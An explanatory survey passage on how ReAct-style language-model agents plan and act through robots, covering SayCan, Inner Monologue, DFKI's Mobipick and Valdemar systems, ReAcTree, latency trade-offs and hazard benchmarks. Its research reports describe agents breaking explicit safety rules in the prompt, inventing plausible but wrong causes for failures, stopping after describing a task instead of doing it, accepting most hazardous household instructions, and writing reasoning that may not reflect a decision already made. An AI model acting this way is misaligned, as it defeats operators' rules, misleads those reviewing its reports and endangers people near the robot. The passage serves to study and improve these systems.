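It is much harder to tell which part of the text mattered. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences stating whether a file was locked, the model's choice changed in just one pair of runs. The model's action depended more on the conclusion and plan that followed than on a statement like "beta.log is unlocked", which a reader might take as the reason for moving the file. Correcting one false fact in a thought may therefore fail to correct the action. In the keychain repair, Yao and colleagues also added hints about what to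 do.

Even when a thought influences an action, the model may have leaned towards a decision before writing reasoning that fits it. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied how reasoning models from four families decide whether to refuse a request. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and found that it could predict the decision from the first token of the reasoning. The decision was already strongly encoded before the model wrote what looked like deliberation. The study covers only refusals, and a search agent can't know what a page contains before reading it. Still, a thought that weighs both sides doesn't prove that the outcome was open when the model began to write.

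## Connecting the loop to a robot

ALFWorld gives an agent the name of every object in view and a reply to every command. A robot starts with camera images and joint readings, so its builders have to write software that turns these into text and the model's commands into movement. Two Google systems from 2022, SayCan and Inner Monologue, contained early versions of that software.

### SayCan

Ahn and colleagues gave their kitchen robot a list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". In SayCan, PaLM doesn't write commands freely. The harness reads off how much probability PaLM gives to each description as the next line of a plan. A separate model, called a value function, estimates from the camera image how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

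$$k^* = \arg\max_k \; p(\ell_k \mid i, h)\; p(c_k \mid s, \ell_k)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the description of skill $k$, $i$ is the user's instruction, $h$ is the list of skills already run, $s$ is the current situation, and $c_k$ means that the skill succeeds. The harness then adds the chosen description to the plan and repeats the calculation until the option "done" scores highest.

Suppose a user asks for help with a spill and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, PaLM might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, while the value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.05 for picking up the sponge and 0.27 for finding one, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Ahn and colleagues show a real run in which the value function similarly changed which action the robot chose.

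The value function learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails. The average reward from a given situation therefore equals the probability of success.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct series of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so the planning carried over better than the movements. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The largest drop, from 64% to 18%, was on 11 instructions whose correct plan depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it.

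PaLM caused about two thirds of SayCan's errors. On long tasks it often chose "done" too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with requests like "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Ahn and colleagues found that PaLM could handle some such requests if it first wrote an explanation. For example, it wrote that the user wanted a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, so it would bring the lime soda. These explanations are very close to ReAct thoughts, though Ahn and colleagues showed only a few successful runs.

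SayCan's main weakness was that PaLM received no feedback on whether a skill had worked. If the robot dropped a can, the plan still listed "pick up the can" as a finished step. The value function could respond to the new camera image, but it had no way to pass that information to PaLM.

### Inner Monologue

In *Inner Monologue* (2022), Huang, Xia and colleagues added text reports to the planner's context after each skill. One kind of report stated whether the skill had succeeded, and another listed the objects in view. They tested the method on the same type of kitchen robot and kept SayCan's value functions. In some runs, a person interfered to make a skill fail. The table gives success rates in percent.

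| Task | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50.0 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Handling objects and driving | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Using drawers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Handling objects, with interference | 12.5 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Handling objects and driving, with interference | 0.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Using drawers, with interference | 0.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
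| All runs | 30.8 | 48.7 | 60.4 |

SayCan almost never recovered from interference, because nothing prompted PaLM to try a failed skill again. The 120 runs seem to have been split among the three methods, so most single-task figures probably come from fewer than ten runs each. The overall gain of 30 points is more reliable, because with about 40 runs per method it is nearly three standard errors.

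A second experiment, with a robot arm at a table, tested the two kinds of report separately. The arm stacked blocks or sorted food from condiments, and Huang and colleagues added random errors to its grip. The arm succeeded in 20% of runs when the planner received only one list of objects, made at the start. The success rate rose to 45% with an updated list alone, 40% with success reports alone, and 90% with both. The initial list could miss a block hidden under another one, and a planner without success reports didn't retry a failed grip.

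In the kitchen, a person supplied the object lists, so the loop achieved its 60.4% with nearly perfect vision. Huang and colleagues tried two automatic detectors on ten of the runs. One missed 28% of the objects. The other missed fewer, but only about 40% of its detections were correct.

The success reports in the kitchen came from software that compared images from before and after the skill. A false report of failure only leads to another attempt, but after a false report of success, the planner continues as if the robot had the cup. To reduce false reports of success, Huang and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict which skill the two images showed, and the harness reported success only if that prediction matched the skill the robot had attempted. The planner still sometimes chose objects that weren't there, despite correct reports.

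In ReAct's terms, these reports are observations, and the model still has to write thoughts about what they mean for the task.

### A current design

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) that puts a ReAct-style loop on top of a robot's existing skills. The indoor robot, Mobipick, has a wheeled base, one arm, a two-finger gripper and a camera at the end of the arm. It moves tools and boxes between three tables.

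A small model called the router first sorts each spoken request. Questions and small talk go to a chatbot that can't move the robot. Tasks go to the planner and executor, which is OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with four tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `reflect` | Records a short note and changes nothing in the room |
| `act` | Runs exactly one skill and returns its result |
| `get_semantic_environment_representation_snapshot` | Returns a list of known facts about the room |
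| `check_for_events` | Returns anything that has happened outside the plan since the last check |

A `reflect` note is a thought in the form of a tool call. In DFKI's examples the tool returns "ok", as Yao's ALFWorld code did after each thought. o3 also reasons outside these notes, so they are an incomplete record of why it chose an action.

When the planner stops, a third model, the goal completion critic, reads the log and judges whether the task is finished.

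### Defining the skills

The developer first decides what the model can command. Mobipick has eight actions: `navigate`, `move_arm`, `perceive`, `pick`, `place`, `insert`, `listen` and `speak`. A call such as `act("pick", "multimeter_1", "table_3")` starts a series of ordinary robot programs that choose a grasp, calculate a path for the arm and monitor the movement. DFKI's *Mobipick Labs System Demonstration* mentions predefined grasps and pre-recorded arm positions, so the model doesn't have to work these out.

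Without a fixed list of skills, a model may suggest actions that the robot can't perform. Besides the skills' names, the model needs a description of what each skill requires and the state it results in. For example, Mobipick's arm still extends over the table after a `pick`. According to DFKI's *Agent Prompt Record*, which contains the system's prompts, the model must then move the arm to its "transport" position before driving, or risk a collision. A safer design, following OpenAI's advice to merge functions that always run together, would have `navigate` pull the arm in automatically, so the model wouldn't have to call a separate function.

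*LEO-RobotAgent* (Chen, Luo and Meng, 2025) gives each tool a name, a description and a setting for whether it is available in the current task. The same framework can then run different robots with different sets of tools. It also requires the model to write its reasoning before the action in each reply, so that the reasoning can influence the action.

A robot can plan a task correctly and still fail if it can't carry out the steps reliably. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, it planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

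### Describing the room

The system must next turn sensor readings into statements the model can use. When Mobipick points its camera at a table, software identifies the objects, estimates their positions and produces facts such as `on(multimeter_1, table_3)`. Other facts give the robot's location and arm position. The language model receives these facts but no images or coordinates.

A model without this information has to plan from assumptions about the room. That does no harm if the user supplies every position in advance. Chen and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to deliver three bottles between known coordinates. An open-loop model, which wrote the whole list of actions beforehand, completed 69% of the runs perfectly, compared with 63% for their loop. But the open-loop method could not attempt a task that involved searching for a bottle, because it could not use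 what the camera detected.

Simple facts also leave out geometry, but a robot told to "put the mug next to the plate" needs a position in space. In *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning*, Źróbek, Pulli and colleagues (2026) used a second model to work out this position from the objects' positions and sizes. The main model sends it only a phrase such as "to the left of the plate". The second model's positions were consistent for "on top" and "next to", but for "behind" they had a variance of 0.76 m², a typical spread of almost 90 cm. Źróbek and colleagues attribute this mostly to errors in the vision software.

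Builders must also decide how to treat missing facts. In the chatbot's prompt, also part of DFKI's *Agent Prompt Record*, every missing fact counts as false, so a box with no listed contents counts as empty. The same rule would be dangerous for a planner, because a table the robot has never looked at also has no listed contents. The planner's prompt therefore includes a warning that the snapshot is incomplete and that the robot may have to search.

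Some facts are missing from the snapshot because the robot can't sense them. Mobipick has no software to detect whether an object is in its gripper. The model has to rely on the result of the last `pick` in its context, and if the object slips out on the way, the snapshot won't show that it's gone.

### Returning success or a specific error

Every skill in the DFKI system returns a short text. If the model names an input that doesn't exist, it gets an error immediately and can correct the call. If the movement fails, the harness takes a brief diagnosis from the robot's logs, such as an infeasible grasp or an unreachable position.

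These failures need different responses. If an object is out of reach, the robot may only need to move, but trying again from the same place would fail. Lima and colleagues found that a model without explicit feedback may invent a plausible but wrong cause. In one Inner Monologue run, the robot failed to pick up a purple block, and the failure report did not include a cause. After a person added that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one and finished the task.

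A simulation can hide problems with this step if it always reports success. Źróbek and colleagues' system reached 86% on 24 test scenarios, but a stand-in program answered the pick and place calls. The observation "You have picked up 011_banana" could hardly be wrong, because no physical gripper was involved. They tested only picking on a real robot. The plans were correct, but the arm bumped into another object in one trial, and a person sometimes had to correct the grasp because the camera was miscalibrated. The 86% therefore measures planning and is little evidence of whether the agent could recover from a failed grasp.

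### Reporting outside events

A skill's result doesn't report everything that can happen during a task. A user may change the request, the battery may run low, or someone may press the emergency stop. Without a way to learn of these events, the agent would carry on with an outdated task or keep sending commands to an arm that can't move.

The DFKI agent has to call `check_for_events` to get this information, normally after each action. It can't respond while a skill is running. Lima and colleagues point out that a faster response would require monitoring events in parallel and letting the harness cancel skills partway through.

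The wording of the tool's reply also matters. In one of DFKI's written examples, the tool reports an emergency stop and the agent asks the user to release it. The next check returns an empty list, and the agent concludes in its note that the user has released the stop. But the tool returns only events since the last check, so an empty list could equally mean that nothing has changed. Stating separately in the snapshot whether the stop is active now would remove the doubt.

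### Refreshing old information

A snapshot describes what the robot last saw, and people may have moved things since then. Even if they haven't, an object's recorded position may be too far off for a grasp after the robot drives, because Mobipick's estimate of its own location is imprecise. The prompt requires a new `perceive` before every `pick` that follows a drive.

In another of DFKI's examples, the snapshot lists a multimeter on table 1, but the user has said it is on table 2. The robot looks at table 1 again, the old fact disappears from the snapshot, and the agent goes to table 2 and finds the multimeter there. An agent that trusted the original snapshot would have tried to pick up the multimeter from table 1.

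Placing an object also requires fresh information, because the robot could put it down on top of something else. This can affect the order of the plan. Mobipick turns its gripper over to look at a table, which would empty a full box if it were carrying one. It therefore has to inspect the destination first, go back for the box, and then put it down based on what it saw earlier.

### Deciding when the task is finished

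A text game can check whether its goal has been met, but a robot usually has no such check. In SayCan, PaLM ended the task by choosing "done", sometimes too early. In tests by Lima and colleagues, o3 explained how to do a feasible task and then stopped without moving anything.

They added the critic to catch this. Its prompt, also in DFKI's *Agent Prompt Record*, allows three verdicts: the goal is achieved, the agent made a genuine attempt and should stop, or the agent should continue. The second verdict prevents endless attempts at something the robot can't do. The critic must consider the logged actions and snapshots as well as the agent's statements, but it has no tools, so it can't check the room itself.

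Lima and colleagues don't report how often the critic was right, and Chen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. When Chen and colleagues added a second model to evaluate the plans and results throughout the task, only 13% to 19% of runs were perfect, compared with 47% to 63% for their single-model loop. The evaluator often called for a new plan when nothing was wrong. DFKI's critic has fewer chances to disrupt a good plan because it runs only after the planner has stopped.

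### One command from start to finish

Suppose a user asks Mobipick to bring a multimeter to table 1. The router passes the request to the planner. The run below is adapted from DFKI's written example of a similar task. The failed grasp in step 3 is invented, and the response to it follows the prompt's rule for failed actions. The table omits the event check after each action.

| Step | Note in `reflect` | Call | Result |
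|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to know where the multimeters are. | Snapshot | Robot at table 3, arm at home; `multimeter_1` on table 3, `multimeter_2` on table 2 |
| 2 | One is on this table, but I need its exact position. | `perceive` table 3, `multimeter_1` | Success |
| 3 | The position is fresh and within reach. | `pick` `multimeter_1` | Failure: infeasible grasp |
| 4 | Any multimeter will do, so I'll tell the user and try the other one. | `speak` | Success |
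| 5 | My arm may still be over the table. | `move_arm` home | Success |
| 6 | It is safe to drive. | `navigate` table 2 | Success |
| 7 | I have moved, so I must look again. | `perceive` table 2, `multimeter_2` | Success |
| 8 | I can pick it up now. | `pick` `multimeter_2` | Success |
| 9 | I must pull my arm in before driving. | `move_arm` transport | Success |
| 10 | The multimeter belongs on table 1. | `navigate` table 1 | Success |
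| 11 | I need to find free space. | `perceive` table 1 | Success |
| 12 | There is room for the multimeter. | `place` `multimeter_2`, table 1 | Success |
| 13 | The task is done, but my arm is extended. | `move_arm` home | Success |

The new plan in step 4 depends on three pieces of text in the context: the user's request for any multimeter, the error, and the earlier fact about table 2. If the user had asked for `multimeter_1` specifically, the agent could not have substituted the second multimeter and would have had to look for another way to grasp the first or ask for help.

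DFKI's example also ends without another look at the destination table, so the critic would have to rely mainly on the `place` skill's report of success. Mobipick can't sense what is in its gripper, so it would be sensible to add a final `perceive` to check that the multimeter hadn't fallen on the way.

### Tests on the indoor robot

Lima and colleagues ran four experiments with Mobipick, using both the real robot and a simulator. They describe what happened but give no success rates, and for some experiments they don't say which runs used the real robot.

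The first command was to put the multimeter in the box and bring it to table 2. In most runs, the agent found the multimeter, picked it up, found the box, put the multimeter inside and delivered the box. Sometimes it put the box down without checking for free space. In other runs it wasted time by finding both objects before returning to pick up the first. It usually finished the task despite these faults.

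In the second experiment, a user asked for "any tool I can use to screw with". The robot saw a screwdriver and a power drill, and chose the screwdriver because it was lighter, although the prompt lists it as hard to grasp. The planned movement would have driven the gripper into the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The agent detected the stop through its event check, waited for the user to release the stop, and tried the screwdriver again. The user then asked for the drill instead, and the robot picked it up. The agent responded well to the user's corrections, but the user had to prevent the collision.

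The third experiment tested planning around the full-box problem. The robot had to take a box containing a multimeter from table 3 to table 2. It correctly inspected table 2 first, then fetched the box and delivered it without spilling anything. However, an entry in the published prompt's list of past mistakes already describes this situation, with the same two tables and a multimeter in the box, and gives the correct order of steps. If the agent had that entry during the test, its success is evidence that it can follow a written correction, but not that it can find such a plan by itself. Verma and colleagues raised a similar ambiguity about closely matching examples.

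In the last indoor test, the robot had to move every object to table 2. It used a box to carry several things at once and also collected a bleach bottle that the prompt didn't mention. While it was grasping the bottle, a tight cable on its arm triggered the emergency stop, and it resumed after a person intervened. It once put the box down on table 2 without looking again. This caused no damage only because the table still had plenty of room. At the end, the robot went back to check that table 1 was empty.

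### Moving the system to a farm robot

DFKI then adapted the system to Valdemar, an outdoor robot that drives between fixed points and scans plants. This took about one day. The developers replaced the prompt's description of the robot and its surroundings, its rules about objects and actions, and its list of skills. They also connected the same tools to Valdemar's software. The loop and the general structure of the prompt stayed the same.

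The state description needed new sources. On Valdemar, software converts the satellite position into the nearest known location, or "unknown" if the robot is outside the mapped area. It reports the battery as okay, low or critical. The safety rules also changed. For example, Valdemar must not drive around inside its shelter and must be at a set entry point before docking.

The abstract of *Agentic AI for Robot Control* describes a deployment on two physical robots, but the Valdemar tests took place only in simulation. The project page labels all three tests as simulations.

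In the first, the agent had to scan five points that the command listed by exact name. It checked the battery, left the shelter, scanned all five and returned to dock without problems. In the second, the developers started the robot with little charge and made the battery drain faster. The agent repeatedly broke off its route to recharge, then continued from where it stopped. But if the battery became low during a drive, the robot kept going, perhaps away from the charger, until the drive ended.

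The third test used impossible commands. When told to fly to Paris, the agent explained that it couldn't fly and that Paris was outside its area. It also refused to do a somersault, but offered driving patterns that it couldn't perform either. The robot couldn't act on these offers because its skills were limited to a fixed list.

A one-day transfer is impressive, but it was easier because Valdemar already had working skills behind a similar programming interface, and its tests involved no grasping or placing, which had caused much of the trouble indoors. A robot without reliable skills would need far more work before a language model could control it.

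### Recurring failures

Lima and colleagues call their system flexible but fragile. Its behaviour varied even when the task stayed the same. When nobody specified how far to charge Valdemar's battery, the agent stopped at 80% in some runs and at 90% or 100% in others. That difference was harmless, but Mobipick also varied in whether it checked a table before putting something down on it.

The agent also broke explicit rules. It sometimes made several event checks in quick succession, although the prompt forbids two in a row, once in capital letters, and the list of past mistakes describes a run with three. It also occasionally placed objects without looking, despite a ban that appears in the instructions, the practical tips and the list of past mistakes.

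Lima and colleagues often had to repeat a safety rule in several parts of the prompt to make the agent follow it more reliably. Such long prompts can contain contradictions. In DFKI's prompt, some examples use an action called `drive`, though the list of permitted actions has only `navigate`. In one example, the robot inspects the destination in advance, as the rules require, but according to a later note in the same example, it must "place blindly". Nobody has measured whether these inconsistencies affected the agent, but a model may copy them.

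In slides from April 2026, Lima and colleagues plan larger tests that would separate failures of perception from failures of reasoning. They also plan to remove parts of the prompt one at a time to see which matter. Stronger models than o3 may follow the rules more consistently. But ordinary code is a better place than the prompt for a rule that prevents collisions. The `place` skill could return a specific error instead of running if the robot hasn't looked at the table recently.

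## Long tasks, slow models and safety checks

Mobipick's multimeter run took 13 steps. Many household chores take far more, and a robot that does them in a single ReAct loop faces three problems. The record of the run grows until the current goal is hard to pick out, people and objects may move while the model is generating text, and the robot may do something it can't undo.

### Long tasks

By the fortieth step, much of the context concerns finished or abandoned subgoals, and the model may repeat a search or skip a step.

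Small failures also add up. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and nothing checks the results, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 85% per step, a ten-step task succeeds only 20% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, work out how much checking and retrying helps. Suppose an evaluator judges each attempt correctly with probability $\alpha$, and the robot tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure, up to $k$ attempts. The chance of another try after an attempt is

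$$r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$$

and the chance that the step ends in a real success is

$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}$$

With five attempts allowed and an evaluator that is right 95% of the time, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the ten-step task succeeds 91% of the time. The task's success rate falls to 64% if the evaluator is right 80% of the time, and to 14% if its verdicts are random, which is worse than not checking at all. The formula assumes that every retry starts afresh and does no harm, which is optimistic for a robot. If the evaluator wrongly reports a failure, the robot might break a plate by trying to put it down again.

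In Wang and colleagues' system, Thea, the harness runs the evaluator after every manipulation, whether or not the model calls it. Thea also limits how much the context grows. The instructions stay fixed, and the harness replaces the camera images, distance readings and scene summary before each decision. Only the history grows, and the harness condenses its older parts when the context is nearly full. Separate task notes record the goal, the current phase and what has happened so far.

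#### A tree of agents

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, divide a long task among several ReAct agents, each with its own subgoal and its own context. To ReAct's actions $A$ and thoughts $L$, ReAcTree adds a third choice, which is to split the goal:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L \cup E, \qquad E = F \times L$$

An agent splits its goal by picking a control-flow type from $F$ and writing a list of subgoals in plain language. The harness creates one agent for each subgoal, and the original agent waits for the outcome. The new agents can split their own subgoals in the same way, so the tree grows during the run.

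| Control-flow type | How the harness runs the subgoals | When the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | In order, stopping at the first failure | Every subgoal succeeds |
| Fallback | In order, stopping at the first success | One subgoal succeeds |
| Parallel | All of them, one after another despite the name | A majority vote of the results |

The agents share a working memory, in which the harness records where any of them has seen each movable object. An agent can query it with a command such as "recall location of juice". An episodic memory holds records of individual subgoals from earlier successful tasks. The harness puts the records most similar to an agent's subgoal in that agent's prompt as examples.

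In one run, the instruction was to make sure that there was a wine and a juice on the coffee table. The first agent split this into a subgoal for each drink, joined by a parallel node. The robot hadn't been given the wine's location, so the tree used fallback nodes, which start a search of the next room when one search fails. The wine was in a bedroom. The agent responsible for the juice had only information about the juice in its context, not the long record of the wine search. If an earlier agent had noticed juice in a fridge, the juice agent could have looked up the location in working memory and gone straight there. An ordinary ReAct agent with the same kind of working memory never left the kitchen and didn't find the wine.

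Order matters more in another ReAcTree example, where the task is to put a cooked potato slice in the fridge. ReAct sliced the potato and put it in the fridge raw. ReAcTree used a sequence of four subgoals (get a knife, slice the potato, cook it, put it in the fridge), so it could not put the slice in the fridge without cooking it first.

#### Results by model

Choi and colleagues tested both methods on WAH-NL, a set of instructions for a simulated home with several rooms. The table gives the percentage of 100 test tasks that each agent completed.

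| Model | ReAct | ReAct with working memory | ReAcTree | ReAcTree with working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8 | 16 | 21 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 30 | 33 | 32 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 10 | 13 | 18 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 26 | 31 | 48 | 61 |
| Mistral, 7B | 6 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 9 | 11 | 26 | 38 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 33 | 33 | 49 | 49 |

The best-known comparison, 61% against 31%, is between the two versions with working memory, a gap of more than four standard errors. The tree alone did not always help much, since the larger Llama model gained only two points until it also had working memory.

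All the agents in this table, including the ReAct ones, had examples from episodic memory. Without either memory, the larger Qwen model still did better with the tree (31% against 13%), but the smaller one did worse (2% against 7%). A weak model apparently needs well-matched examples to use the tree at all. This is similar to Verma and colleagues' finding about ALFWorld prompts.

Fallback nodes account for much of the benefit. When agents could use only sequence nodes, the larger Qwen model's score fell from 61% to 46% and the larger Llama model's fell from 58% to 36%. Removing only the parallel nodes changed neither score.

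The gains were smaller on ALFRED, the 3D household benchmark behind ALFWorld. ALFRED's tasks are shorter and take place in one room, and Choi and colleagues compared only the versions with working memory on it. In unfamiliar rooms, the tree added 6.6 points for the smaller Llama model and 4.6 for the larger one, and it raised Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 29.7% to 36.2%. The smaller gains are consistent with the tree helping mainly with long searches and multiple subgoals.

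#### What the tree costs

On 19 tasks that both methods completed with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ReAct took 109 seconds on average and ReAcTree took 199. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to extra decisions, but ReAcTree made only 25% more decisions and took 82% more time, so each decision must also have taken longer. However, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ReAcTree took only 70 seconds and solved 30% of the 100 tasks, almost as many as the 70-billion-parameter model with ReAct (33%).

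The tree did not shorten inputs much. The longest was 6,977 tokens for ReAcTree and 8,316 for ReAct, and average lengths were almost the same because examples filled most of each prompt. Current models can read far more than this, so the benefit probably comes from keeping irrelevant history out of each decision and from better-matched examples, rather than from keeping inputs within the context limit.

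Of the larger Qwen model's 39 failures with the tree, 13 were failed searches, 12 were execution mistakes such as confusing two objects, and 10 came from vague instructions like "give me 2 drinks". Only four came from splitting the task badly, but the system cannot correct a bad split.

### When the world moves while the model thinks

A robot moving at speed $v$ travels $d = vt$ during a model call that lasts $t$ seconds. A drone flying at a moderate 5 m/s travels 15 metres during a 3-second call. If its camera can detect obstacles only 10 metres ahead, the drone must fly slower than 3.3 m/s to get an answer before it reaches them, and slower still to leave room for braking. An indoor robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 1.5 metres in the same time, enough to hit a nearby table.

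A model call can realistically take three seconds. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.2 to 0.4 calls a second without extended reasoning, or 2.5 to 5 seconds per call. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 corrections a second, or roughly 250 during a 3-second call. A low-level controller or a trained policy that reacts quickly by itself therefore handles the balancing.

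Even when a controller handles the motors, the planner's delay affects which task the robot does and where it goes. Engineers can make the robot wait, let a faster process act in the meantime, or finish the planning before the robot moves.

#### Stopping to think

Waiting for the model is the simplest solution and suits a wheeled robot or a fixed arm, which can hold still safely. A hovering drone uses up its battery while it waits, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air at all. People can also move things during the wait, so a cup may be gone by the time the robot reaches for it.

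*AgenticCache* (2026) found that model calls for planning took more than 70% of the running time of the embodied agents it measured. In Choi and colleagues' tests, ReAct with the larger Llama model made about 60 decisions per completed task at 1.8 seconds each, or nearly two minutes in total. Because the simulated home stayed still throughout, these delays lengthened the tasks but never caused a failure.

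#### A fast process and a slow one

A robot can avoid most of the waiting if a fast controller handles ordinary situations and calls the language model only when it gets stuck. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way to find an object, such as a bed or a television, in an unfamiliar building.

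At every step, the fast controller updates a map, scores places by how closely the view towards them matches the target, and moves the robot. It also stores the room types, objects and images it has seen, with their positions. A ReAct loop starts only in four situations:

- the robot keeps bumping into something, and choosing a different destination hasn't helped
- every unexplored area is far away
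- no unexplored area is left on the current floor
- the search of this floor has stalled, and the robot knows of other floors

In one run, the robot was looking for a television and the nearest unexplored area was far away. The model read text descriptions of the candidate areas but could not decide between two of them. It then requested a stored image of each, so it could compare them without sending the robot back to look. It chose the one that opened onto a kitchen and living area, and the robot found the television there.

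Lan and colleagues compared several versions on 2,000 runs in a simulator made from scans of real buildings.

| When the agent calls the model | Success rate (%) | Model calls per run | Thinking time per run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the four situations above | 68.75 | 5.00 | 17.2 |
| As above, but the fast controller chooses among distant areas | 65.35 | 1.49 | 5.7 |
| As above, but also for choices among nearby areas | 64.80 | 8.87 | 24.3 |

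Calling the model for distant areas added 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) and about 11 seconds per run. Calling it for nearby areas as well took even longer and removed the gain, probably because the fast controller already chose well among nearby areas and the model sometimes overruled it. When the harness supplied images all at once instead of on request, success fell to 65.05%, with almost the same thinking time.

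On a second set of buildings, which were larger and had more kinds of target, the full system succeeded in 47.29% of runs. The tests used static simulations, so they show the benefit of calling the model selectively but not how the robot would cope with people walking past.

The design also limits each run to 20 model calls. If the service fails repeatedly or a single decision takes longer than 180 seconds, the system switches the model off for the rest of the run and the fast controller carries on alone. Three minutes is acceptable for an indoor robot that can wait, but a drone flying at 5 m/s would cover 900 metres in that time.

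Running the two processes in parallel works better in a changing environment. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes AgileThinker, in which a fast thread chooses an action at each update while a slow thread keeps planning. The fast thread can read the slow thread's unfinished reasoning. Giving the fast thread more time lets it respond better to recent changes, but leaves it with less of the plan to use.

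#### Calling the model on a drone

In *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2026) varied only the rule for when a drone calls a remote model. A small trained controller flies the drone, and the remote model can choose from a fixed set of recovery skills, such as repairing the local route or holding position. Each result comes from 40 simulated flights.

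| When the drone calls the model | Success, easy scenarios (%) | Success, hard scenarios (%) | Calls per flight, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 87.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Once | 97.5 | 75.0 | 1.0 |
| At regular intervals | 85.0 | 62.5 | 3.0 |
| When hand-written rules detect trouble | 92.5 | 97.5 | 1.2 |
| When a trained classifier expects a call to help | 100.0 | 95.0 | 1.0 |

In the hard scenarios, with dead ends and blocked routes, the timing of calls mattered more than their number. The results of the trained classifier and the hand-written rules differed by one flight, so the classifier's advantage there was needing slightly fewer calls.

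The result for regular calls partly reflects how flights were scored. Any failure of the remote service counted as a failed flight, and more calls give the service more chances to fail. In the easy scenarios, regular calls led to six failed flights and six service failures. Counting service failures this way is fair if the drone depends on the service, but it doesn't mean that the model's advice was bad.

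Park and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, towards a goal behind an obstacle. It failed all ten flights without the model and succeeded in all ten with one model call per flight. This is strong evidence for one situation, but the tests didn't include wind or outdoor flight.

#### Planning once

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) uses the language model very little during the flight. The model writes the whole mission in one call, using the drone's current state and a list of detected objects. For "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the plan is `takeoff(5)` followed by `forward(3)`. Ordinary software then runs the steps in order and calls the model again only if a step reports a failure, up to a limited number of times.

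For a mission of ten tool calls at 3 seconds each, a ReAct agent would spend about half a minute reasoning, much of it while the drone is in the air. PEACE would plan once, before takeoff, so a person could also inspect the full plan before the flight.

Uysal and colleagues tested PEACE on 108 instructions in simulation but report neither success rates nor delays, so the case for it rests on its design. They found that plans were most reliable when the instruction contained exact distances or coordinates. Tasks that involved finding an object depended on whether the detector had registered it.

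When the model plans only once, it no longer receives the result of each step. If the target moves or a new obstacle appears, the model gets this information only when a step fails and returns an error. A step that fails without an error is worse, because the remaining steps run as if it had worked. Park and colleagues' figures give some idea of the size of this drawback, since a single call to the model succeeded in 75% of hard flights, while well-timed calls succeeded in at least 95%.

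The loss is larger when the agent has to search. On WAH-NL, Choi and colleagues also tested an open-loop method based on *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, which writes the whole plan at the start. It completed at most 1% of tasks with any model, against 6% to 33% for ReAct. The planner could not know which room or cupboard held the object. In *CAPSafe*, by contrast, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a full description of a simulated home and found no significant benefit from ReAct over a plan written in one go. Planning once is therefore a reasonable choice for a survey flight between known coordinates, but not for finding a lost phone.

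### Actions that can't be undone

A software agent can work in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system where mistakes do no lasting harm, and it can often restore an earlier version of a file. A robot has neither safeguard when it drops a glass or heats a metal spoon in a microwave, so its builders have to prevent such mistakes. One option is to rely on the model's own judgment.

#### How often models avoid hazards

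Early tests measured whether agents would refuse dangerous instructions. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), SafeAgentBench gave household agents 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and the agents refused only 5% to 10% of the hazardous ones. An agent that accepts a dangerous task may still fail at it, and agents carried out at most 69% of the detailed hazardous tasks.

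More often, the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from the robot's surroundings. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed hazards in simulated kitchens. For example, a robot that has to wash a butter knife might find a phone in the sink, and should take the phone out first. They showed each model the same scenes both with a question about whether there was a hazard and as a step in a task it had to carry out.

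Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. With a text description of the scene, it recognised 92.5% of the hazards when asked but dealt with only 60.1% of them while acting. From images alone, it recognised 52.5% and dealt with 33.1%. These scores come from only 100 examples because of the cost. Among the open models, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 VL was best at recognising hazards. With a description, it recognised 60.8% and dealt with 12.3%.

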